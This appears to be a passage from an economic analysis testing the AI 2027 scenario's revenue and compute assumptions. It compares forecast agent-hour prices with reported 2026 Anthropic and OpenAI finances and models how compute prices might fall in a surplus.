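The leader passes narrowly, with $40 billion left in 2027 after paying for compute. In another of Dean's tables, compute costs for the four quarters of 2027 add up to $120 billion, which would leave only $20 billion for staff and everything else.

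The other $660 billion is harder to account for. Dean expects that by the end of 2027, Google will devote 90 percent of its compute to developing advanced AI and Meta will devote 80 percent. Together with the other leading developers and a Chinese national project, they use roughly three quarters of the world's compute. In proportion, these six developers would have to bring in about $600 billion a year. After the leader's $140 billion, the other five would need to average more than $90 billion each, even though they are falling behind in the scenario. Google and Meta could pay part of their share out of advertising, but Dean shows finances that balance only for the leader and gives no revenue for the other five.

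Dean's figures for the leader have been reasonable so far. He put the leader's share of the world's operating AI compute at about 9 percent at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent. He expected the leader to spend at a yearly rate of $40 billion in 2026. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure close to that rate, at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI has budgeted $50 billion, so two companies are now spending at about the level Dean expected of the leader.

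### Where the leader's revenue would come from

The revenue figure draws on work by FutureSearch, a forecasting company that helped write AI 2027. In *OpenAI Revenue Projections to 2027*, FutureSearch examines how OpenAI could grow from about $7 billion in annual recurring revenue in early 2025 to $100 billion by mid-2027. (Annual recurring revenue is run-rate revenue from only subscriptions and similar repeat sales.) No company has grown from $1 billion to $100 billion that fast, but FutureSearch finds that the record time has been falling by about 40 percent a decade.

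| Source of revenue | 2025 | Mid-2027 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumers | $3.8B | $14.5B | 3.8 times |
| Tools that assist employees | $2.3B | $17.4B | 7.6 times |
| Agents | $0.5B | $62.6B | 125 times |
| Total | $6.6B | $94.5B | 14.3 times |

The text gives the total as $99 billion. The agents would work as assistants, customer service representatives, analysts and other knowledge workers, software engineers, and researchers. FutureSearch expects them to sell for a significant fraction of the salaries of the workers they replace.

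This is a sketch of how revenue could reach $100 billion: FutureSearch started from that target and concluded that only a huge new business in agents could reach it. Its ordinary forecast for OpenAI was much lower, with a median of $41 billion and a range of $11–70 billion, apparently for 2027, according to Gradient Flow's *OpenAI's $125B Claim*. The two numbers are not quite comparable, because AI 2027's leading company stands for whichever lab is ahead, and the best of several labs will usually earn more than any one chosen in advance. Even so, the scenario requires something close to the best case.

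OpenAI projects revenue of more than $280 billion in 2030 (Ghaffary, 2026). If world spending stayed at $1 trillion a year after 2027, Cahn's rule would require about $1.84 trillion of revenue in 2030. OpenAI's projection is about 15 percent of that, which would pay for the low end of the leader's share of compute in AI 2027 but fall well short of the 20 percent at the high end.

### How many agents the leader could sell

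We can also check the revenue against the number of agents, but Dean describes the agents that work inside the leading company in much more detail than the ones it sells. In the last quarter of 2027, the company uses 35 percent of its compute for research experiments, 22 percent for generating training data, 20 percent for training and 4 percent for monitoring its models. Only 6 percent runs the AI researchers, because more researchers would just wait for compute to run their experiments. The remaining 13 percent goes to customers.

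| Leading company in 2027 | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute in use (H100e) | 7M | 9M | 12M | 15M |
| Share running research agents | 6% | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| Copies of the research agent | 300,000 | 400,000 | 500,000 | 600,000 |
| Tokens per second per copy | 230 | 290 | 360 | 430 |
| Share serving customers | 20% | 19% | 18% | 13% |
| Research agents at human speed (calculated) | 6.9M | 11.6M | 18.0M | 25.8M |
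| Customers' agents at human speed (calculated) | 23M | 37M | 54M | 56M |

A token is a piece of text about three quarters of a word long. In the first quarter, 300,000 copies at 230 tokens a second produce 69 million tokens a second. If a person thinks at about 10 tokens a second, this matches the output of 6.9 million agents working at human speed. Customers get 20 percent of the compute, 3.3 times as much as the research agents, so on equally efficient hardware they would get the equivalent of 23 million such agents.

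On average over the year, about 42 million agents work around the clock, for a total of 371 billion agent-hours. A full-time worker covers 40 of the 168 hours in a week, so the agents supply as many hours as about 178 million full-time workers. To earn $140 billion, the company has to charge an average of 38 cents per agent-hour.

The compute behind an agent-hour costs much less than that. Applying the customers' share of compute to the quarterly costs gives about $20 billion for the year, or a little over 5 cents an agent-hour. Most of the remaining 33 cents pays for compute that customers never use, so the break-even price depends heavily on how much research the company does. If it stopped research and sold all its compute, it could cover its costs at a fraction of the price, as long as customers bought several times as many hours.

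Dean's summary and tables give different figures for the research agents. The summary describes about a million copies at the end of 2027, thinking at 500 words a second, while the table lists 600,000 copies at 430 tokens a second. If the summary is right, the number of agents working for customers would average about 55 million over the year, and the price would drop to 29 cents.

### Changing the assumptions

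The 38-cent estimate assumes that customers' agents run as efficiently as the research agents, which use specialized chips that the company designs itself. For the same amount of computing, those chips move data in and out of memory twice as fast as an H100, and memory speed usually limits how many agents a chip can run. The estimate also assumes that customers buy every available hour, including nights and weekends, and that all revenue comes from agents. If a third of the revenue came from chatbots and other products, as in FutureSearch's sketch, agents would have to earn only 25 cents an hour.

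The most doubtful assumption is that 10 tokens a second equals the work of one person. That rate is a fair estimate of how fast people think, but agents may need far more tokens than people to do the same work.

Epoch AI estimated how many "digital workers" OpenAI could deploy with GPT-5. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 480,000 H100 GPUs for serving models at the time. Epoch AI put the daily output at about 19 trillion tokens, based on separate calculations from that hardware and from the number of ChatGPT messages. A person who thinks at 380 words a minute for eight hours produces about 240,000 tokens, so the output would match 80 million workers. But METR, an organization that tests AI models on tasks it has timed people doing, found that GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour. By that measure, OpenAI had the equivalent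 of 2.4 to 24 million workers. Epoch AI combined the approaches and got a median of 7 million, with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. The estimate applies only to tasks that GPT-5 could do, so it does not mean that OpenAI could have replaced 7 million employees.

Epoch AI's seven million workers on 480,000 H100e come to about 15 workers per H100e. Dean's leading company gets the work of nearly 100 people from each H100e that serves customers. At Epoch AI's rate of 15, the company's customers would receive the work of about 26 million people and would have to pay around $2.55 an hour for it.

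| Assumption changed | Price needed per hour |
|---|---|
| None | $0.38 |
| Human speed is 10 words a second (about 13 tokens) | $0.50 |
| Chips have an H100's balance of memory speed and computing | $0.75 |
| Customers buy half the hours | $0.75 |
| Customers buy only 40 hours a week per agent | $1.58 |
| An hour's work takes 100,000 tokens | $1.05 |
| An hour's work takes 1 million tokens | $10.50 |

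Several of these assumptions could be wrong at once. If the chips were ordinary, half the hours went unsold and an hour's work took a million tokens, the price would be about $42.

Benchmarks of real hardware suggest that Dean was not wildly optimistic about how many agents a chip can serve. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes a test that replays the work of real coding agents and counts how many a system can serve at an acceptable speed. Nvidia's GB300 served 57.5 agents per chip and the older H200 only 1.4, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper*. If a GB300 counts as about 2.5 H100e, as the similar B200 does in Dean's forecast, that is 23 agents per H100e. Dean's forecast, converted to agents working at human speed, has 17 research agents per H100e in the first quarter of 2027 and 26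 in the fourth. The models and speeds differ, so the close match is weaker evidence than it looks. Because the H200 serves so few agents, owners of older chips would need a much higher price per agent-hour.

The world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, according to Li in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. Because the required revenue depends on what the chips cost, running more agents on the same amount of compute lowers the price needed per agent-hour, provided that customers buy the extra hours.

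### Comparison with wages

All these prices are below what a software engineer earns. Epoch AI estimates that an hour of debugging costs $50 to $100 in pay for an engineer, and that having GPT-5 do the same task costs $1 to $10. The GPT-5 estimate assumes a price of $10 per million tokens, close to the roughly $10.50 implied by Dean's 38 cents for 36,000 tokens. The leading company in AI 2027 could therefore meet its revenue forecast by charging about as much per token as GPT-5 cost, for far more capable agents. Even at $42 an hour, the agent would cost slightly less than the engineer, although the employer would also have to pay someone to check its work.

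The number of hours is much harder to believe. The United States has about 100 million knowledge workers, and this one company would sell as many hours of work as 178 million workers provide, using about 3 percent of the world's AI compute. The Wachters value the average cognitive worker's output at $175,000 a year. At that rate the agents' work would be worth about $31 trillion, roughly the size of the US economy, and the company would collect less than half a percent of that value. Either an agent-hour is worth much less than an hour of a person's work, or buyers would pay far less than the work is worth.

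The company would need to sell fewer hours if it could charge more. At $10 an hour, a fifth of the low end of an engineer's pay, it would earn $140 billion by selling about 4 percent of the hours it could supply, equal to the work of 7 million full-time workers. At the same rate, the whole industry would earn its $800 billion by doing the work of 40 million. That would be a large change in the labor market, but much smaller than one would expect from the number of agents.

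The required revenue is a modest share of all wages. The world pays roughly $55 trillion a year in wages, according to a figure a reader gave Cahn, and $800 billion is about 1.5 percent of that. If spending stayed at $1 trillion a year, the required share would eventually be 3.6 percent under Cahn's rule and 7.3 percent under Bain's ratio. Agents cannot do most of the jobs that earn those wages, since many are physical or require someone to be there, so the required revenue would be a several times larger share of wages for computer work.

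### What the agents would earn at today's prices

Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, make the same kind of calculation for the chips that companies can actually expect to receive. They use expected shipments of high-speed memory, the scarcest part, to estimate how many chips manufacturers could build from 2025 through 2027. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, those chips could run 33 to 171 million of today's best agents at once, and these agents would work as many hours as about 140 to 700 million full-time workers. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open model that is cheaper to run, the same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents, working as many hours as 8 billion workers.

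Dean's efficiency figure is close to the one for DeepSeek, so the forecast in effect assumes that the best agents of 2027 will need about as little compute to run as an efficient open model does now. If all 100 million H100e in AI 2027 ran agents as efficiently as the leader does for its customers, they would supply as many hours of work as nearly 10 billion people. With the efficiency of today's best agents, the leader would have to charge between $5 and $27 an hour instead of 38 cents. Part of this difference arises because Li and Bye count each running session as one agent even when it works much faster than a person.

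They also estimate that if only 20 percent of the compute served paying customers, at the prices labs now charge developers, revenue would be $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. The labs' actual revenue has been growing about fivefold a year. On that trend, it would reach an annual rate of roughly $1 trillion by the end of 2027, which is 19 to 38 percent of the estimate. If revenue followed that trend, either average prices would have to fall by 60 to 80 percent or much of the compute offered to customers would go unsold.

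Revenue of $1 trillion a year would still satisfy Cahn's rule, which requires about $890 billion a year over five years for the $2.2 trillion in 2025 to 2027 capex at the Wachters' five companies. It would fall far short of Bain's ratio, which requires $4.4 trillion a year to sustain the spending the Wachters forecast for 2027.

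## What customers pay for AI work in late 2026

AI revenue can reach $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027 only if the labs' revenue keeps growing about fivefold a year. The best evidence on whether it can comes from Anthropic, which published its accounts in October and November 2026, before its initial public offering. OpenAI is still private, and most press figures on its finances come from investors and leaked documents.

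### Anthropic

Anthropic's revenue grew from $386 million in 2024 to $4.6 billion in 2025, according to IANS's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue* (2026). Revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, about twelve times the $1.38 billion from a year earlier, according to Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026).

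Anthropic's run-rate revenue was higher still, at $81 billion on October 31. Ehsan (2026) explains in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion* that Anthropic multiplies usage fees from the last 28 days by 13 and adds its monthly subscription fees multiplied by 12. For example, usage fees of $5 billion and subscriptions of $1.35 billion would give about $81 billion. No outsider has verified the number. It moves with holidays, and it can include charges to customers Anthropic later finds to have broken its rules.

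Anthropic's revenue growth has slowed a lot. Revenue rose 144 percent in the second quarter and 47 percent in the third, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Growth within the third quarter was probably slower still. Third-quarter revenue annualizes to $68 billion, which reflects sales around mid-August. Ehsan calculates a run rate of about $71 billion at the end of September, which reflects sales around the middle of that month. Sales therefore rose only about 5 percent between those two points. In October the run rate rose 14 percent. Growth over the two months averaged about 9 percent a month, or a little less than threefold a year. These monthly figures are rough, because run rate and accounting revenue do not measure quite the same thing, but they are far below the tenfold growth on which Dwarkesh Patel based his argument.

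In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz blames the slow summer mainly on the product, because people disliked several versions of Claude Opus while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra impressed them. He expected growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter, and October fits that prediction. Anthropic expects its growth rate to decline over time, and told investors that "we cannot assure you that it will continue to grow at all."

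More than 11,900 Anthropic customers each paid at least $100,000 in the twelve months to September, up from about 950 a year earlier. More than 1,900 paid at least $1 million, and about 250 paid at least $10 million. The count includes some individual professionals as well as organizations (Rijo 2026, *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*).

Most of the growth seems to come from existing customers. Anthropic reports net revenue retention of about 900 percent, meaning that a group of customers now pays about nine times what the same group paid a year ago. If that measure covers roughly the same period as the twelvefold rise in revenue, these customers account for about three quarters of current sales. Their higher spending also explains much of the jump in the number of large customers, since a customer who paid $12,000 a year ago and now pays nine times as much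 has crossed the $100,000 threshold.

Customers pay far more than it costs to serve them. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, puts the cost of the tokens that Anthropic served in the first half of the year at $2.4 billion, against revenue of $16.3 billion, which would be a gross margin of about 85 percent, in line with Dwarkesh Patel's guess. Research uses up most of the difference. Anthropic had an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. It attributes the loss mainly to $5 billion of compute rented at short notice and at high prices, and to $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Its margin excluding those charges and pay in stock was 15 percent, down from 19 percent.

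### OpenAI

OpenAI's revenue was about $10 billion in the third quarter, up almost 50 percent from $6.7 billion in the second and almost three times its revenue a year earlier. Dina (2026) reports in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* that its adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion, according to documents The Wall Street Journal saw. OpenAI therefore spent about $2.09 for each dollar of revenue. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, gives a larger loss of $13.5 billion, perhaps because it includes costs that the adjusted figure leaves out.

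OpenAI ended September with annualized revenue of roughly $50 billion. Four times the quarter's revenue is only $40 billion, so sales must have risen quickly during the summer. At the end of November, annualized revenue was still about $50 billion, some 20 percent below OpenAI's plan, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Forlini (2026) describes in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut*. The plan must therefore have been for about $62 billion.

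The Journal's sources blame the plateau partly on the poor reception of OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2. They also say customers have not increased their spending. OpenAI responds that advertising is growing fast and that its run rate from business customers doubled in the third quarter. That doubling came before the plateau, so it doesn't contradict the report.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
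| Revenue, second quarter of 2026 | $11.6B | $6.7B |
| Revenue, third quarter | $17.0B | about $10B |
| Adjusted operating margin, third quarter | 15% | −109% |
| Annualized revenue, end of September | about $71B | about $50B |
| Latest annualized revenue | $81B (October 31) | about $50B (November 30) |

The gap between the companies is somewhat smaller than it looks, because Anthropic counts the full price of what cloud companies sell on its behalf, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some sales of this kind.

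Anthropic grew slowly while OpenAI was growing quickly, then sped up in October as OpenAI stalled. Some customers are probably switching between the two, so part of one lab's growth comes at the other's expense, and it is safer to look at their combined revenue. That was $27 billion in the third quarter, 48 percent more than in the second and over five times as much as a year earlier.

### Against AI 2027 and the required revenue

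In AI 2027, the leading company has $45 billion of revenue in 2026. Anthropic had earned $33.2 billion by the end of September and, at October's rate, would have passed $45 billion in late November. It is on course for about $53 billion for the year, and OpenAI for about $35 billion.

The scenario's leading company has $140 billion in revenue in 2027. To match that, Anthropic's sales would have to keep growing by a little over 6 percent a month from October onward, roughly doubling in a year. They have recently grown faster than that, so Dean's revenue forecast, which looked close to a best case when he made it, now looks ordinary.

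The five companies behind the leader are a bigger problem for the scenario, because they would have to average more than $90 billion each in 2027. OpenAI, the strongest candidate among them, has stayed at $50 billion for two months.

Any comparison of the industry's total revenue with the required sums has to avoid double counting. Suppose a maker of tax software pays $100 for Claude through Amazon's cloud. Anthropic records $100 in revenue. Amazon records a $20 commission, plus $40 that Anthropic pays to rent Amazon's chips. The recorded revenue adds up to $160, but the software maker paid only $100. If the software maker then charges accountants $150 for the finished feature, final customers have spent $150 on AI, though some of that pays for the software maker's own work.

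The clearest total therefore starts with the labs' sales and leaves out what they pay cloud companies. Anthropic and OpenAI together sell $131 billion a year. Under Cahn's rule, the equipment bought in 2026 needs to bring in $300 billion a year, and the equipment that companies buy in 2025 and 2026 in the AI 2027 scenario would need to bring in $400 billion. The two labs' sales are about a third of that $400 billion.

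But the two labs used much less than a third of the compute when Epoch AI last estimated it. At the end of 2025 they had about 2.9 million of the 16 million H100e in operation, or 18 percent. Their share of the $400 billion would be $72 billion, and they earn well over that. Even if their share of the compute has doubled since then, they would need only about $145 billion, which is not much more than they earn. The rest of the requirement applies to chips that rank advertisements, serve other cloud customers or train models at Google, Meta and xAI. Barclays estimates that Amazon will earn only $8.5 billion from AI this year excluding the two labs, which suggests that ordinary cloud customers are not covering much of the rest.

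In AI 2027, the sum required for the buildout doubles from $400 billion in 2026 to $800 billion in 2027. The labs' revenue has grown much faster than that over the past year, but the picture for the past two months is less clear. The two labs had $121 billion of annualized revenue at the end of September. Since then, the total has grown at a pace of 1.6 times a year if Anthropic's revenue was flat in November, or 2.6 times if it grew as it did in October. Willingness to pay is therefore now growing at about the rate the buildout needs, with little margin.

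### How much of it pays for agents

About 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, or $13.1 billion, came from businesses that pay by usage. That is a reasonable guess at the share that comes from agents doing the work of employees, because agents use far more tokens than people who ask a chatbot questions. The true share could be lower, because a company that has a model summarize a million emails, one call at a time, also pays by usage. It could also be higher, because some programmers run agents on a subscription.

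At October's run rate, 80 percent would be $65 billion a year. FutureSearch's sketch for OpenAI had agents bringing in $62.6 billion by mid-2027, so a different company may already have an agent business of that size, months earlier. If only half of the usage fees pay for agents, that business is about half the size in the sketch.

Much of the money comes from programming. Patience (2026), in *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, attributes the rise in Anthropic's run rate, from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $47 billion in late May, mainly to business adoption and the company's coding agent, Claude Code. Customers also use the models for accounting and other office work, but Kedrosky's worry that the boom depends on software engineers remains unresolved.

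The heaviest known users of agents work at the labs. In mid-August, the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 of AI a day, Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) put the figure at $2,400 a day at list prices by November, though the earlier figure may have been calculated at different prices. Some researchers reach $23,000 a day, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (2026).

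Spending $2,400 a day comes to $600,000 over a year of 250 working days. If a million engineers outside the labs each spent that much, it would bring in $600 billion, three quarters of what the industry needs in 2027. But an engineer who costs $100 an hour costs $800 a day. An ordinary employer would spend $2,400 a day on that engineer's agents only if the agents did the work of three more engineers and there was enough useful work for all of them.

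OpenAI does not pay that price. Its researchers use computing that the company has already paid for or reserved, and if its costs are anything like Anthropic's, usage listed at $2,400 costs a few hundred dollars to provide. The use has a real cost if OpenAI could have sold the same computing to someone else, which is not obvious with sales flat since September. The $2,400 is good evidence that agents are useful to people who know them very well, but we can infer little from it about what anyone else would pay.

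Adoption outside engineering at OpenAI is more encouraging for sellers. The company's engineers had mostly moved from ChatGPT to its coding agent, Codex, by December 2025. Legal, finance and recruiting staff followed around April 2026 and moved much faster. OpenAI reports that the average lawyer or recruiter there now generates more than 85 percent of their output with Codex. So the agents do have uses outside programming. But these employees work for the company that makes Codex, so they don't pay for it and have colleagues who can fix it.

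Use is much more uneven among OpenAI's business customers. The company surveyed 9,000 workers at about 100 firms in late 2025. The most active saved over ten hours a week, and the median worker saved 40 to 60 minutes a day, according to AI Native Landscape's *The 6x Gap*, a summary of the survey. The difference arose among workers at the same firms with the same tools. Across firms, the top 5 percent now use 3.5 times as much AI per worker as a typical firm, up from twice as much a year earlier, according to Tokenfeed's summary of later OpenAI data. This widening gap could mean that typical firms have a lot of catching up to do and will spend more as they do it, or that the heavy users have the most suitable work and the others will never catch up.

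### Why passing a test is not a sale

AI agents' abilities have improved faster than even the labs' revenue. The Remote Labor Index measures how often agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as the professionals whom clients paid to do them. The best agent scored 2.5 percent when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21 percent.

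Fable 5.2 came out on November 9, so none of Anthropic's published revenue reflects it. Models that can finish only about one freelance project in five already support a business of $131 billion a year, which suggests that customers are mostly buying help with parts of a job while an employee supervises. If finishing whole projects is worth much more to them, sales should jump over the next few quarters.

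One reason they might not is the cost of checking. Suppose a task costs an employer W when a person does it. An agent succeeds with probability q, someone has to check the result at a cost of c, and a person redoes the task from the beginning after a failure. Using the agent saves money only if its price p satisfies

p < qW − c

OpenAI's own measurements give realistic values for q. Its agents finished 46 percent of research tasks of two to four hours without help. Of these tasks, they succeeded at 79 percent of the ones that involved monitoring a training run and 25 percent of the ones that required complex code for running models. For a three-hour task at $100 an hour, W is $300.

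| Agent's success rate | Most an employer would pay if checking takes 30 minutes | If checking takes 90 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | $25 | nothing |
| 46% | $88 | nothing |
| 79% | $187 | $87 |

With 90 minutes of checking, the agent that succeeds 46 percent of the time is not worth using even for free. The formula somewhat understates the agent's value, since a failed attempt often contains something useful. But it helps explain why programmers, who can often test an agent's work in minutes, bought first. A lawyer who has to read a contract line by line gains much less from an agent with the same success rate. Small improvements can also matter a great deal. Going from 46 to 79 percent more than doubles what the employer would pay in the first column, and raises it from nothing to $87 in the second.

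Some mistakes cost much more than redoing the task. Anthropic told investors that it is unclear when an agent's actions legally bind the organization using it, and whether the liability limits in Anthropic's contracts would hold up (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*). It also said that human reviewers may not be able to keep up with agents' speed, and that a severe enough incident could exceed what insurers can cover. Given these risks, a hospital may let agents draft letters to patients but not handle prescriptions, however well the agents score on tests.

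An agent also needs access to the files and systems that an employee would use, and someone has to grant, limit and maintain that access. In OpenAI's survey, workers who used AI for seven kinds of tasks saved five times as much time as those who used it for four. Setting up each additional use takes work that the price of tokens doesn't include.

Budgets set another limit. A customer who spent $100,000 with Anthropic a year ago, and whose spending grew at the average rate, now spends $900,000. Another year of the same growth would bring the bill to $8.1 million. A software budget can cover the first increase, but the second probably has to come out of salaries, which means hiring fewer people or laying some off. Companies usually make such decisions once a year, after much debate. OpenAI's customers may have reached this limit in the autumn, though a disappointing model would also have kept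 their spending flat.

### Investors' money that comes back as sales

Amazon and Google own large stakes in Anthropic and also sell it computing power. PitchBook (2026) describes them as both its largest investors and its "largest revenue counterparties." If Amazon invests $10 billion in a lab and the lab spends the money on Amazon's cloud, Amazon reports $10 billion of sales that no outside customer paid for. Investors who see the growth may value the lab more highly, in which case Amazon also records a gain on its stake. Amazon's second-quarter profit included a pre-tax gain of $53.4 billion, mostly from Anthropic.

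This inflates the cloud companies' figures more than the labs'. Amazon's cloud revenue grew 39 percent in the third quarter and Google's grew 103 percent, but Ehsan points out that it is hard to tell how much of that would exist without their investments. Anthropic's $17 billion is less affected because it measures what customers paid for Claude.

Customers, rather than investors, have paid for nearly all the compute that Anthropic has used so far. The company's operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used in the first half of 2026, partly because customers paid early and Anthropic paid suppliers late. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion of it, so Amazon's and Google's investments are mostly unspent.

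At OpenAI, customers covered about 48 percent of costs in the third quarter. Investors paid for the rest, and a good part of that went to cloud companies and chip makers. The company expects to use up $45 billion of cash this year. It has $130 billion, enough for almost three years at that rate, but Forlini reports that it is struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round even after lowering its target. Some of its summer growth also came from steep price cuts, which investors in effect subsidized.

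Customers paid about 70 percent of the labs' combined costs in the third quarter, far more than Zitron's argument implies. The true share is probably a little lower, since some customers are startups that buy tokens with venture capital and would spend less if investors lost interest in AI.

### Renewals, spending per customer and sales outside coding

Anthropic's customers can mostly cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. At the end of June they had committed to about $10.8 billion of future purchases, less than they bought in that quarter alone, while Anthropic has since committed to spending some $895 billion, nearly all of it on compute. The company is trying to move large customers to multi-year contracts that offer lower prices in exchange for a fixed minimum spend. Few of those contracts can have come up for renewal yet. A renewal at a higher minimum will be better evidence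 of the value of agents than any month of usage, because the customer will have finished experimenting and its finance staff will have reviewed the results.

Spending per customer matters because retention of 900 percent cannot last. The industry's revenue has to double in 2027 to keep up with the scenario. New customers would have to supply a quarter of all sales if existing customers increased their spending by half, and half of all sales if existing customers spent no more than they do now. The number of large companies that have not yet tried AI is limited.

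Knowing sales outside coding would help most in deciding whether Kedrosky or the optimists are right. If coding makes up 60 percent of the two labs' $131 billion and stops growing because most programmers already use agents, everything else would have to grow 3.5-fold in a year for the total to double. If coding's share is 80 percent, everything else would have to grow sixfold.

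## What happens to prices and utilization when compute is plentiful

The labs earned those sums in a year when computing was scarce. If chips become plentiful, the price of computing could fall a long way, because AI chips cost a lot to buy and very little to run. Long-distance bandwidth has the same cost structure, and its price collapsed after the fiber-optic boom of the late 1990s.

### Why a surplus pushes prices below cost

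A company that buys an H100e in 2026 pays about $23,000, including the building and the power supply. Spread over the 43,800 hours in five years, that is 53 cents an hour if the chip runs constantly and 88 cents if customers use it 60 percent of the time. Dean puts the power requirement at 700 watts, so electricity at 8 cents a kilowatt-hour costs less than 6 cents an hour.

| Per H100e | 2026 hardware | Dean's forecast for 2027 |
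|---|---|---|
| Purchase price | $23,000 | $15,000 |
| Power requirement | 700 watts | 550 watts |
| Capital cost per hour of use, at 100% utilization | $0.53 | $0.34 |
| At 60% | $0.88 | $0.57 |
| At 30% | $1.75 | $1.14 |
| Electricity per hour | $0.06 | $0.04 |

At 60 percent utilization, the 2026 buyer breaks even at about 93 cents. But once the chip is paid for, renting it out for 7 cents is still slightly better than switching it off. The price can therefore fall by about 94 percent before owners would switch machines off. If staff and repairs tripled the running cost, it could still fall by 84 percent. Later buyers could also push the price down. If hardware got as cheap in 2027 as Dean expects, a new owner would break even at 61 cents and could undercut the 2026 buyer by a third.

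Suppose ten companies each own 100,000 H100e and charge $1 an hour for each one, and at that price customers want only 80 percent of the capacity. Each company takes in $80,000 an hour. If one of them cuts its price to 95 cents and wins enough customers from the others to fill its idle chips, it takes in $95,000 an hour and pays only about $1,100 more for electricity. The other nine lose customers, so they also cut their price to 95 cents. Unless the lower price has attracted new customers, a fifth of the chips are idle again, and any of the ten can gain from another cut. They would all be better off at $1, but an agreement to hold the price there would be illegal in most countries.

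Owners stop cutting the price when it is low enough for customers to want all the chips, or when it reaches the running cost and owners start switching machines off. How far the price must fall to fill every chip depends on the price elasticity of demand. If the elasticity is a constant e, and capacity is k times what customers buy at $1, that price is k^(−1/e) dollars.

| Elasticity | Price if capacity is 1.25 times what customers want at $1 | Price if capacity is twice what they want |
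|---|---|---|
| 2 | $0.89 | $0.71 |
| 1 | $0.80 | $0.50 |
| 0.5 | $0.64 | $0.25 |
| 0.2 | $0.33 | $0.03, so owners switch some chips off |

With an elasticity of 1, customers buy twice as much when the price halves, and the industry's revenue stays the same. With a lower elasticity, revenue falls. Even constant revenue may not cover the cost of the extra chips. Owners break even at about 58 cents when every chip is in use, so those in the second column lose money unless the elasticity is well above 1.

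Growing demand can absorb a surplus of compute. If customers wanted twice as much every year at any given price, a 25 percent surplus would last only about four months, provided that nobody added more chips. But companies are adding chips quickly, and JPMorgan expects shipments of AI chips to rise from 16.3 million in 2026 to 23.3 million in 2027, according to *AI*, a newsletter post about chip rents (Parekh, 2026). A glut can begin even while demand is growing very fast, if capacity is growing faster.

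### How much more customers buy when prices fall

Prices for AI models have been falling for years without a glut of compute. Epoch AI found in March 2025 that the price of reaching a fixed score on a test fell 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the test, with a median of 50-fold. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) finds that token prices fell roughly 600-fold from 2020 to 2026, or about threefold a year. The rates probably differ partly because Epoch AI holds the model's ability constant, while customers keep moving to better models.

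Usage has grown over the same period. OpenRouter is a marketplace where developers buy access to most companies' models. Its volume grew from 12 billion tokens a week in February 2024 to 164 trillion in October 2026, according to *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026). We can't use this nearly 14,000-fold increase to estimate the price elasticity of demand, because OpenRouter also gained customers, the models improved, and programming, which uses a lot of tokens, now accounts for half of the usage that OpenRouter classifies.

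*State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on the same marketplace, compares models at different prices and finds that demand is inelastic overall. Businesses pay high prices for critical tasks, while hobbyists choose cheap models. The study also finds some evidence of the Jevons paradox, in which greater efficiency makes something cheaper and total use rises. A few very cheap, fast models attracted so many new uses that total consumption rose. But comparing models doesn't show what would happen if all prices fell together, because the expensive models are usually better.

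Elasticity probably also varies a lot among customers. *AI Token Futures Market* (2026), a proposal for trading tokens as a commodity, predicts that developers building prototypes will be very sensitive to price, makers of business software much less so, and operators of robots and self-driving cars hardly at all. If the last two groups grow as a share of the market, a given surplus or shortage will move prices further, as it does with electricity. This would move the market down the rows of the table above.

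The price war between OpenAI and Anthropic in autumn 2026 provides a rough test. Anthropic's token prices have fallen 49 percent since late August, according to Parekh. Phillips (2026) reports in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* that usage has surged while spending on AI has slowed sharply. Anthropic's annualized revenue still rose from about $68 billion in mid-August to $81 billion in October. If most of the price cut had come by then, it must have been selling more than twice as many tokens as in August. OpenAI's revenue stayed at about $50 billion through October and November.

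The two labs' combined revenue therefore grew despite the price cuts. But some of that growth would have happened at the old prices, so the elasticity of demand may well be below 1. Ara Kharazian, an economist at the payments company Ramp, told Phillips that the companies using AI the most are also slowing their spending the fastest, because a fairly cheap model can now do much of their work. If these companies have simply learned to economize earlier than others, the slowdown may spread to other customers, which would be bad for sellers.

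### Wages or compute

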